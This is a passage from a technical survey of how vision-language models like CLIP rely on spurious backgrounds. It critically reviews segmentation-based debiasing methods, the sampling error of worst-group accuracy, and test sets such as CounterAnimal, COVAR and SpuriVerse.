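RaVL clusters image regions to infer which of them are misleading, and mislabeling a region can strengthen the wrong association. The methods in this section instead use a segmentation model to outline the object that the class name refers to, and count everything outside the outline as background. They treat all of the background alike, so nobody has to find out which part of it misleads the vision-language model.

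This works only if the software outlines the right object and the misleading feature lies outside it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used masks to classify objects separately from their surroundings, without training, on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and three other datasets. It found masks simple and effective against spurious backgrounds, as long as one can reliably tell which segmented object to classify. *Concept Regions Matter* describes object-background pairings, such as zebras with grassland and sharks with water, as a dominant source of spurious correlations in vision-language models, so the misleading feature often lies outside the object, but not always.

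### AutoBackSwap: pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, use masks to build new training images in which the background says nothing about the class. On Waterbirds, their method works as follows:

1. A person looks at 287 training images, each divided into a 16 × 16 grid, and marks the cells that contain part of the bird. This took one annotator a little over four hours.
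2. A small neural network, the detector, learns from these images to estimate how likely each cell is to contain part of the bird. It then processes the whole training set.
3. Two thresholds turn the estimates into two masks. A strict mask cuts out the bird with as little background as possible. A generous mask removes every cell that might contain some of the bird, so that none of it stays in the background.
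4. AOT-GAN, a network that fills holes in pictures, completes the background where the bird used to be.
5. To make a training image, the method takes a random bird and rotates, resizes and shifts it. It then picks one of the two classes at random and pastes the bird onto the background of a random image from that class.
6. An ordinary classifier trains on these images with the average loss.

Step 5 uses the class label in place of the missing background label. Half of the backgrounds come from pictures of waterbirds, 95% of which show water, and half from pictures of landbirds, 5% of which show water. About half of the new images therefore show water, whichever bird is in front. This even split is unnecessary, because drawing from all the backgrounds at random would still put water behind the same share of waterbirds and landbirds, 26%. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% when the class label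 guided the choice, 93.1% with fully random backgrounds and 93.8% with true background labels.

Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on class labels and used CLIP only as a zero-shot baseline. One could fine-tune CLIP on the same composite images, since the first five steps do not depend on the classifier. Captions made from class names would stay correct, but a human-written caption such as "a duck on a lake" would become false once the duck is placed in a forest.

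The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over five runs. In the columns marked "none", the training data contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water.

| Method | ResNet-50, usual data | ResNet-50, none | Vision Transformer, usual data | Vision Transformer, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
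| Deep Feature Reweighting | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
| Chang and colleagues (2021) | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

Group-based methods can't help when there are no rare images. AutoBackSwap creates rare images itself and loses only about a point. Chang and colleagues' method also performs fairly well with a ResNet-50. It too creates altered images, but it needs an exact mask for every training image.

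On the usual training data, AutoBackSwap's lead over group-based methods is less certain. Group DRO's 82.2% is well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues had reached with it, perhaps because Roder and Schweighofer stopped training according to plain validation accuracy. They used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to tune the other settings for both AutoBackSwap and the baselines, so AutoBackSwap also relied partly on group labels. They reused those settings for the runs without rare groups.

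Waterbirds suits AutoBackSwap unusually well because its test images are cut-out birds on new backgrounds, almost exactly like the training images AutoBackSwap makes.

The other two datasets avoid this problem because an image generator produced each picture as a whole. Spawrious shows four dog breeds in six kinds of place, and has six versions with different pairings of breed and place in training and testing. AutoBackSwap had a higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on five of them, with the largest gain from 34.5% to 72.5%, and practically the same on the sixth. It also beat group DRO on five. On a dataset of four vehicle types, where the training and test backgrounds were swapped, ERM reached 9.5%, group DRO 4.8% and AutoBackSwap 87.2%. Replacing the rough detector's masks with exact ones raised AutoBackSwap's result to 90.1%.

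A large zero-shot CLIP model beat AutoBackSwap by 9 to 18 points on three of the six versions of Spawrious, but scored 31.5% on Waterbirds. Someone who already has a CLIP model should therefore test it before replacing it with even a well-trained smaller classifier.

Labelling too little of the object did far more harm than labelling too much. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the 287 training masks included only cells that the bird filled completely, but changed little when they included every cell with at least one pixel of the bird. Filling the holes with the image's average colour instead of AOT-GAN lowered accuracy by only about two points.

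### LAS-CLIP: giving the mask to the encoder

A different approach leaves the image unchanged and gives the mask to CLIP's image encoder as a second input. *Alpha-CLIP* (2023) adds a fourth channel next to red, green and blue, set to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The weights for this channel start at zero, so the mask has no effect at first. Training then updates the whole image encoder while the text encoder stays frozen. One training example in ten is an ordinary image-text pair with a mask that covers the whole image, which helps the model remain useful when no region is specified.

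Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *LAS-CLIP*, freeze all of CLIP's weights and train a small adapter with 116,000 to 145,000 parameters. It acts on attention, the operation by which each patch in a Vision Transformer collects information from the others. In the last three layers, the adapter adds a matrix $A$ to the scores that determine how much patch $i$ takes from patch $j$:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+A\right)V,\qquad A_{ij}=\tau\sum_{c}G_{ic}F_{jc}$$

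Here $QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$ contains the original scores, and $V$ contains the information to be collected. $F_j$ describes the mask at patch $j$, and $G_i$ depends on what patch $i$ currently represents. The strength $\tau$ is learned and starts at zero. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and the adapter computes a separate $A$ for each. Some heads can therefore follow the mask closely while others still attend to the whole scene.

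Suppose the object covers 20% of the patches and a head gives all patches equal weight. If $A$ adds 2 to the score of every object patch, their weights grow by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$ relative to the rest, and the object's share rises from 20% to 65%. LAS-CLIP therefore reduces the background's influence without removing it, since background patches still contribute 35% and earlier layers have already mixed some information about the background into the object's patches.

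The adapter trains on 100,000 images, each with a mask and a phrase that describes the masked region. Its objective is the CLIP loss plus a penalty for moving the image embedding away from the original CLIP's embedding. The penalty protects general recognition, but it could also preserve the original model's reliance on backgrounds.

The main test used ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with an outline of each object. With a ViT-L/14 and correct outlines, accuracy was 73.5% for CLIP, 77.4% for Alpha-CLIP and 77.6% for LAS-CLIP. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on images with the background painted over reached only 63.5%. Dinh-Duc and colleagues also damaged the outlines in three ways:

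- Erosion shrinks the mask, so that it misses the edges of the object.
- Dilation enlarges it, so that it takes in some of the background.
- Shifting moves it to one side, so that it does both.

They measured the damage by the mask's overlap with the true outline (the shared area divided by the combined area) and tested overlaps of about 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Erosion hurt LAS-CLIP and Alpha-CLIP to a similar degree. LAS-CLIP did better under dilation and shifting, with differences of 2.0 and 1.7 points respectively at an overlap of 0.3.

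These experiments measure recognition with a given mask but do not measure spurious correlations, because none of the test sets changes the usual pairing of objects and backgrounds. In ordinary photographs the background usually matches the class, so a model that relies on the background would lose little accuracy when an enlarged mask includes more of it. LAS-CLIP could tolerate dilated masks because it recognises the object well or because it makes good use of the surroundings. Running both models on Waterbirds, which comes with exact masks, would help distinguish these explanations.

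### SegDebias: neutralising the background at test time

Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, train nothing and change each test image instead. They first gave CLIP only the backgrounds of Waterbirds images. When a background alone was more similar to "waterbird" than to "landbird", the full image tended to lean the same way. Their method tries to remove this lean:

1. The user names what the classes describe, such as "bird".
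2. One model draws a box around the bird and another traces its outline inside the box.
3. With the bird hidden, an optimiser makes small changes to the background until it is about equally similar to every class name.
4. The bird goes back into the altered background, and CLIP classifies the result.

With $b$ for the background, $\delta$ for the changes to it, $f$ for the image encoder and $t_i$ for the text embedding of class $i$, step 3 minimises

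$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(f(b+\delta),\,t_i\big)-\cos\big(f(b+\delta),\,t_j\big)\Big]^2$$

and stops when no two similarities differ by more than 0.001. (The formula in the paper adds $\delta$ to the embedding, but the next step adds it to the pixels, which must be what Wu and Cai intended.) This takes less than 70 milliseconds per image on average.

With CLIP's ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.3% to 71.6%, and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.2%. Contrastive adapters, which do require training, reached 86.9% in the same comparison. Smaller models gained less in worst-group accuracy and lost average accuracy. With a ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4%, while the average fell from 79.8% to 74.8%.

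Hiding the background alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 56.5%, so more than half of the improvement comes from what replaces the background. Pasting the bird onto random noise gave 64.3%. A blank area is evidently not neutral for CLIP and may well resemble one class name more than the other. Even a background that SegDebias has balanced might stop being neutral when the bird is added back, because the encoder processes the two together and its output is not the sum of their separate embeddings. Wu and Cai do not report how much of the balance remains.

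They present the method as requiring no knowledge of the bias, and the user indeed never has to mention water. But the user does have to name the target. The other training-free approach described earlier, which chooses prompts for each image, does not require this.

### When masking makes CLIP worse

Masking is less reliable on other data. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested it on eight benchmarks. Their procedure, MARS, clusters the patches of an image, chooses one cluster as the object, blacks out the rest and runs CLIP again on half of the patches. Discarding patches is a common way to save computation. It had little to do with the results, since blacking out the background without discarding anything gave almost the same worst-group accuracy on the three datasets where they tried both. (MARS doesn't save time either. Even its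 faster version took 27.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 15.7 for the unmodified model.)

The table gives worst-group accuracy for an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, along with a diagnostic score, SIM, that should be positive when masking will help.

| Dataset | SIM | Full image | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | +0.051 | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| Waterbirds | +0.044 | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| MetaShift | +0.025 | 86.7% | 52.2% |
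| ImageNet-D | −0.016 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Caltech101 | −0.019 | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | −0.019 | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.021 | 87.5% | 26.3% |
| OxfordPets | −0.024 | 52.6% | 0.0% |

Zawish and Davy summarise this as an improvement of up to 82.5% and a loss of up to 100%, both relative to the original accuracy. The 82.5% is for UrbanCars, but the figures in the table give a relative improvement of 77%, or 17.5 percentage points. The higher number may come from a single run, since the table averages three. The losses of 100% are on OxfordPets and Caltech101, where a "group" is a class. After masking, at least one class in each dataset was never recognised. This failure is serious, but it is stronger evidence of damage to ordinary recognition than of spurious correlations. Average accuracy over the eight datasets fell from 79.9% to 48.2%.

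Zawish and Davy compare single image patches with a general phrase such as "a photo of a bird" to explain why masking helps on some datasets. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, background patches matched the phrase better than the patches they took to be the object. They call this spurious inversion and suggest that it arises because birds vary more in appearance than the places where people photograph them. The background would then become the more consistent signal for the word "bird" during pre-training.

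SIM measures the size of this effect:

$$\text{SIM}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\bar s_{\text{bg}}(g)-\bar s_{\text{fg}}(g)\big)$$

where $G$ is the number of groups, and $\bar s_{\text{bg}}(g)$ and $\bar s_{\text{fg}}(g)$ are the average similarities of background and object patches in group $g$. Computing it on 200 images per dataset without group labels gave the same sign every time. If SIM is positive, the user applies masking, and otherwise a pruning method that leaves the background in place.

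The best evidence for spurious inversion comes from a different experiment, in which one baseline keeps only the half of the patches that best match the text. If those patches mostly showed the bird, this should do little harm, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 50.8% to 18.5%.

### Does the diagnostic predict the outcome?

The sign of SIM was right on seven of the eight datasets, and the reported p-value of 0.035 does correspond to this. If each prediction were a coin toss, the chance of getting at least seven right would be

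$$\frac{\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{9}{256}\approx0.035$$

One of the seven is ImageNet-D, where accuracy was zero before and after masking. Zawish and Davy count this as a correct prediction of harm. They note that leaving it out gives six correct predictions out of seven and a p-value of 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a second test, which compares masking with ordinary pruning on six CLIP models, they count the same kind of tie as a wrong prediction.

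A coin toss is also a weak baseline here. Masking helped on only two of the eight datasets, so always predicting harm would have been right on six, counting the tie in the same way, which is only one fewer than SIM.

The larger problem is that Zawish and Davy choose which patches show the object based on where they expect the spurious attribute to be. If they expect it in the background, they take the cluster that matches the text *least* as the object. If they expect it on the object, as in CelebA, they reverse the rule. The first rule makes the background score higher almost by definition, which makes SIM positive. SIM may therefore reflect little more than what the user already believed about the dataset.

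The results for the six CLIP models fit this suspicion. SIM was positive for every model on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and MetaShift, the three datasets where Zawish and Davy expected a stable background correlation, and negative for every model on the other five. The sign for MetaShift was wrong for all six models. If SIM measured something that a model had learned, we would expect at least a few of the 48 signs to depend on the model.

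Spurious inversion may still be real on Waterbirds. The text-matching experiment supports it, and masking helped there, which would have been unlikely if the chosen cluster had usually missed the bird. Computing SIM with the true bird masks would avoid the circularity. Until someone does this, trying masking on a small labelled sample is a safer way to decide whether to use it than relying on the sign of SIM.

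### Attributes that sit on the object

In CelebA, a mask of the person includes both the hair and the signs of gender, so removing the background leaves the shortcut in place and may remove useful context. Part of the loss that Zawish and Davy measured on CelebA came from filling the background with black. In a separate run, a greyscale fill turned a relative loss of 17.0% into a gain of 5.9%.

A narrower outline can sometimes separate the two. Wu and Cai treated the hair as the target and the face as background, which raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 72.8% to 81.6% but lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 85.1%. This works because hair colour and most signs of gender occupy different pixels. However, hair length and style, which are also related to gender, remain inside the outline.

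Segmentation masks do not help when the class and the misleading attribute occupy the same pixels. If a model recognises taxis by their yellow paint, segmenting the taxi keeps the paint. AutoBackSwap would paste the yellow taxi into many different streets, and colour would predict the class as well as before. Roder and Schweighofer state that their method does not address features entangled with the object. The chest tubes that mislead models for collapsed lungs are also hard to separate, because on an X-ray the tube lies across the lung. A mask of the lung would keep much of the tube, and someone would have to suspect the tube before making a mask that cut it out.

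## 2020 to 2026: How robustness gains are measured on shifted test sets

Nearly every gain described so far is a difference in accuracy on a shifted test set, where the usual pairing of class and spurious attribute no longer holds. The meaning of that difference depends on where the test images come from, how many the smallest group contains, and how the researchers chose the model they tested.

### Composites and sorted photographs

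Waterbirds images are composites of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The experimenters chose the backgrounds, so the waterbirds placed on land should not differ systematically from those placed on water, and any gap in accuracy beyond chance comes from the background. But pasted birds don't look quite like photographs, and a method that trains on similar composites has an advantage.

CelebA and MetaShift contain ordinary photographs sorted by an attribute. These are more realistic, but their groups can differ in ways other than that attribute. For example, cats outdoors may be half hidden by grass and further from the camera than cats on a sofa.

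*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the images in each class by how strongly they show spurious features, then compares the accuracy of 89 models on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked images. Models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. This could be because the models rely on the same spurious features, or because the bottom-ranked images are harder for every model.

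The paper therefore also computes effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the bottom images minus the accuracy expected from its score on the top images. CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after a linear classifier was fitted to its frozen image embeddings using ImageNet labels. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model less robust even when the encoder is unchanged.

### The sampling error of worst-group accuracy

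The Waterbirds test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background but only 642 waterbirds on each. The 34.0% that Yang and colleagues measured for the large CLIP model on waterbirds on land is 218 correct images out of 642. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the group has $n$ test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.9$ and $n=642$ this is 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.3 points either way. Other common test sets have smaller groups:

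| Test set | Images in the smallest group | Effect of one image | 95% margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 642 | 0.16 points | ±2.3 points |
| CelebA | 180 (blond men) | 0.56 points | ±4.4 points |
| MetaShift | 65 | 1.5 points | ±7.3 points |

Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because both models classify the same images. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and if the models are equally good, its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If exactly one model is right on 40 of the 642 images, the margin on the difference is 1.9 points, so a smaller lead could easily be chance.

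Several published gaps on Waterbirds are smaller. With the Vision Transformer, the image loss of Yang and colleagues beat ordinary contrastive fine-tuning by 0.8 points, or about five images. Even if the two models disagreed on only those five, chance alone would favor one model or the other on all five one time in 16. The same doubt applies to ExMap's lead of 0.8 points over George, and to Project-Probe-Aggregate's lead of 0.6 points over the higher published figure for contrastive adapters. On CelebA, ExMap's lead over George amounts to two images of blond men.

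This objection does not apply to larger gaps. For example, debiased prompt tuning beat ordinary prompt tuning by 28 points on Waterbirds, and Project-Probe-Aggregate beat contrastive feature recalibration by 7 points.

Many papers average their results over three or five training runs. This reduces the noise from random initialisation and data order, but not the sampling error, because every run uses the same test images.

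Worst-group accuracy is also biased slightly downward because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on both groups of waterbirds, the lower of the two measured values would average about 89.3%. The bias is greatest when the model is equally accurate on all groups, which is what these methods are designed to achieve.

### Choosing the model without group labels

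The choice of the final model can matter far more than sampling error. The common groups in the Waterbirds training data outnumber the rare ones by 19 to 1. On a validation set with the same proportions, a gain of one point on the common groups therefore outweighs a loss of up to 19 points on the rare ones. Suppose training produces two candidates:

| Candidate | Common groups | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Average with training proportions |
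|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 60% | 97.8% |
| B | 97% | 85% | 85% | 96.4% |

Someone without group labels would choose A on its average, even though its worst-group accuracy is 25 points lower.

*Change is Hard* and Just Train Twice found losses of similar size in real training runs, about 15 and 24 points respectively. Most methods lead their closest competitor by much less.

Published scores for models chosen with group labels show how good a model each method can produce, but someone without those labels may not be able to identify that model. Choosing without group labels could also change the ranking of the methods, because a poor choice can reduce accuracy more for a method whose accuracy varies a lot between settings. A paper could address this by reporting results for both the model chosen with group labels and the model chosen without them.

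### Zero-shot baselines that disagree

Gains over zero-shot CLIP also depend on which baseline a paper uses. Published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14 before any training include 26.5%, 34.0% and 45.3%, while *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* reports 83.6% for a ViT-L/14 and 72.9% for a ResNet-50. Debiased prompt tuning reached 86.5% with a large Vision Transformer, which is 43 points above its own baseline but only 3 points above the 83.6% reported for ViT-L/14.

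Differences in the wording of the prompts probably explain much of the spread. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives accuracies for all four groups, again for a CLIP model from OpenAI, so it is possible to see what changes and what doesn't:

| Source | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Gap | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
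| Yang and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 55.6% | 34.0% | 21.7 | 99.3% | 90.2% | 9.1 |
| *Perceptual Grouping* | 88.3% | 70.1% | 18.2 | 99.1% | 90.5% | 8.6 |

Worst-group accuracy differs by 36 points between the two, but changing the background has almost the same effect on both. They differ mainly in how readily they predict "waterbird". A method could raise worst-group accuracy substantially by correcting only that tendency, without making the model less sensitive to backgrounds. Reporting the accuracy gap between backgrounds within each class would reveal this.

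### Does CLIP fail on blond men?

Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments because, they said, pre-trained CLIP lost no accuracy on blond men, but they gave no figures. Later papers report zero-shot worst-group accuracies on CelebA ranging from 27.0% to 79.6%, which seems to contradict this claim.

The two findings may be compatible. A model that rarely answers "blond" will do badly on both blond men and blond women, so its worst-group accuracy will be low even if it ignores gender. Prompt wording can cause this kind of error, and changing it raised the zero-shot baseline in the Project-Probe-Aggregate paper by about 40 points. Accuracies for all four groups would show whether the findings are compatible, but these papers mostly report only the lowest.

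In the same paper, fine-tuning a linear classifier with ERM lowered worst-group accuracy from 55.0% to 11.9%, although You and colleagues measured 52.8% when they trained the projection layer instead. So even if pre-trained CLIP does not associate blond hair with women, it can learn that association from CelebA's skewed training data. A gain on CelebA after fine-tuning therefore mostly measures how well a method avoids learning a new shortcut, and may be weak evidence that the method can remove one CLIP already had.

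### CounterAnimal: a test set built from CLIP's own errors

Researchers chose many of the standard tests because image classifiers failed on them. CLIP learned from different data, so it may have different weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on spurious features, including 50 known artefacts of existing datasets, and found it more robust than linear classifiers. CLIP did significantly worse on ambiguous class names, such as "crane" for the bird or the machine, and on images containing text.

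Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore built a test set around CLIP's errors, which they describe in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. CounterAnimal consists of wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist:

1. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs for each of a list of animals in ImageNet and removed unclear or wrongly labelled ones by hand.
2. They labelled the background of each photograph as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water or a human.
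3. They classified the photographs with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million pairs from the public LAION collection. It had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names.
4. They kept an animal if this model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

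The result has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees. Wang and colleagues then tested 21 CLIP models, and all of them were less accurate on the hard group. The last column of this selection divides the error rate on the hard group by the error rate on the easy one:

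| Model | Pre-training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
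| ViT-L/14 | DataComp (filtered), 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data make CLIP more robust, while more data alone does not. The drops in accuracy from the easy group to the hard group fit this conclusion. But across all 21 models, the error rate on the hard group was 1.5 to 2.1 times that on the easy group, and the ratio was no lower for the larger models. Larger models may therefore make fewer mistakes on both groups while remaining just as sensitive to the change of background.

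The model used to sort the photographs also has by far the largest drop. Three other ViT-B/32 models lost 22 to 24 points. Some of the difference is probably a selection effect, since the hard group contains the photographs that model misclassified. Wang and colleagues account for this by excluding the ViT-B/32 models and those trained on the same 400 million pairs when they study the effects of scale.

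The same selection effect makes it hard to compare CLIP with classifiers trained on ImageNet. These classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP on CounterAnimal, the reverse of the usual result on ImageNet variants. But each type of model looks worse on a test set built from its own errors, so neither result shows which is more robust in general.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on data with artificial spurious features and found the CLIP loss no more robust than ordinary supervised training. The large lead over ERM that Yang and colleagues found for the CLIP loss on Waterbirds may therefore depend on their setup.

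### How much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from the background?

If CLIP does worse on the hard photographs because of their backgrounds, removing the backgrounds should close the gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tested this by cutting out each animal with a segmentation model and placing it on plain grey. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, the gap between the easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of the original gap therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps unusual poses or more distant animals.

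An image usually yields several possible cut-outs, and the experiment kept the one that gave the correct class the highest probability. This selection requires knowing the correct class, and it raises accuracy even when the segmentation adds nothing. The finding about CounterAnimal holds, because a selection rule that did not use the correct class left almost the same gap (8.8 points). On Waterbirds, however, worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when the correct class guided the choice and only to 86.8% when it did not.

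*Concept Regions Matter* (November 2025) estimates which part of the image led to each prediction. For a Vision Transformer CLIP, the method works as follows:

1. Cluster the embeddings of the image patches with k-means, so that the bear, the snow and the sky might form separate clusters.
2. Prevent the model from drawing on the patches of cluster $k$ in any layer, by setting the attention scores for those patches to minus infinity.
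3. Record how far the similarity between the image and the class name drops, and call this $\Delta s_k$.
4. Give each cluster the weight $w_k=\Delta s_k/\sum_j\Delta s_j$ and draw the weights as a heat map.

Suppose the similarity between a photograph and "polar bear" is 0.30. If hiding the bear lowers it to 0.20 and hiding the snow lowers it to 0.25, the bear gets two thirds of the weight and the snow one third. The formula makes less sense if hiding a cluster raises the similarity. With a third cluster whose removal raises it by 0.05, the weights become 1, 0.5 and −0.5.

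The heat maps seem to identify pixels that matter. When the experimenters gradually replaced the pixels of ImageNet images with noise, starting with the highest-scoring ones, CLIP's accuracy averaged 18.1% over the process, compared with 24.6% when Grad-ECLIP, the best competing method, scored the pixels. Lower accuracy is better here because it means the pixels replaced first mattered more to CLIP's predictions.

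The paper classifies each error by comparing the heat map for the predicted class with a segmentation of the animal. If the map lies mainly outside the animal, the error counts as background-driven. For the remaining errors, GPT-4o judges whether the predicted class looks similar to the correct one.

CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds caused 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones, and the paper concludes that accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds. As a share of all photographs in each group, background-driven errors rise from 2.0% to 3.4%, which accounts for only 1.4 of the 14.5 points by which the total error rate rises.

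This is much less than the 6.5 points that disappeared when the backgrounds were removed. The experiments used different models and measure different things. Snow can help CLIP tell a polar bear from a brown bear. On grass, CLIP lacks that clue and may confuse the two even when its heat map lies entirely on the animal. The paper would count this as confusion between similar classes, although a more familiar background would have prevented it. Its method detects backgrounds that mislead the model, but it can miss errors that occur because a helpful background is missing.

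Zaazou and Thomas adapted CounterAnimal to test fine-tuned models with a known training correlation. They trained classifiers on pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with each species on a single type of background, and swapped the backgrounds in testing. The test set also contains some photographs with the training pairing, so an average over all of it would understate the drop in accuracy. The swapped photographs may still be harder for other reasons. Training a second model with each species on both backgrounds would show how much of the drop remains without the correlation.

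### COVAR: the same object on 20 backgrounds

*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, a test set that shows the same object on different backgrounds. It starts from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model places every object on 20 backgrounds, such as beaches and kitchens, which gives 33,000 images. Eleven further edits of each image change the object's size, viewpoint, orientation or position, bringing the total to 396,000.

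Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points per class. Some classes were hardly affected, while three lost more than 50 points. Errors introduced by the editing model could explain part of these losses.

The paper tested 18 models and reports background-driven errors as a share of each model's errors. This makes models of different accuracy hard to compare, so the last column converts the figure to a share of all images:

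| Model | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| DataComp ViT-B/32 | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| ViT-H/14, trained on 5 billion filtered pairs | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |

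The paper recommends filtered training data and smaller image patches, but its results support this only in part. Among the ViT-B/32 models, the one trained on the filtered DataComp set made more background-driven errors than OpenAI's. With smaller patches, the background-driven share of errors fell from 23.6% to 14.2% for the DataComp models but rose from 14.0% to 15.6% for OpenAI's. When the edits changed the object's size, smaller patches helped in both cases. Changing the size was the most damaging edit overall and roughly doubled the background-driven share for most models.

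SigLIP 2 did poorly here but was the most robust overall of 22 models in a more recent audit, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026). The audit used images containing misleading text, photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and images generated from prompts designed to cause errors. CLIP models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to pixels did worse than ordinary CLIP on some of these images. None of the tests isolates a known spurious attribute, so a model could do well on all of them and still rely on backgrounds.

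### SpuriVerse: shortcuts in models that answer questions

Large vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer, have no fixed set of classes and therefore no fixed groups. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected spurious correlations for such models from their mistakes:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
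2. GPT-4o judged that a spurious correlation might explain 1,717 of these errors, and named the feature responsible. People checked the explanations and accepted 194.
3. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. In one case, the question was about the weather and the feature was an umbrella on a sunny day.
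4. They kept a correlation if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

This left 124 correlations, each with its original image and ten generated pictures containing the feature. Comparing pictures with and without the feature is a good test of an explanation, but ten of each is too few. Suppose a feature has no effect and each of the three models answers half the questions correctly. If their errors are independent, at least one model's accuracy will still drop 30 points about a third of the time. Some of the 124 features may therefore be harmless.

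The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 15 models tested. Guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |

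GPT-4o's score on the original images is low because they were chosen from questions it had already got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, but the ordinary questions used for comparison are a random sample from the same benchmarks and may be easier. The generated images without the feature would be a better comparison, but the main results don't include them. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

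Asking the models to reason step by step had little consistent effect. A prompt that warned about spurious features and told the model to first describe them worked better, raising accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen. However, Llama's accuracy on the generated images without a special prompt was 42.6% in the main results but 29.8% in the prompting experiment, so differences of a few points mean little.

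Yang, Lee and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on some correlations helps with others. They trained on 70% of the 124, used 10% for validation and tested on the rest. The first two columns of results give accuracy on original images with correlations the model had not seen in training:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Qwen, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
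|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
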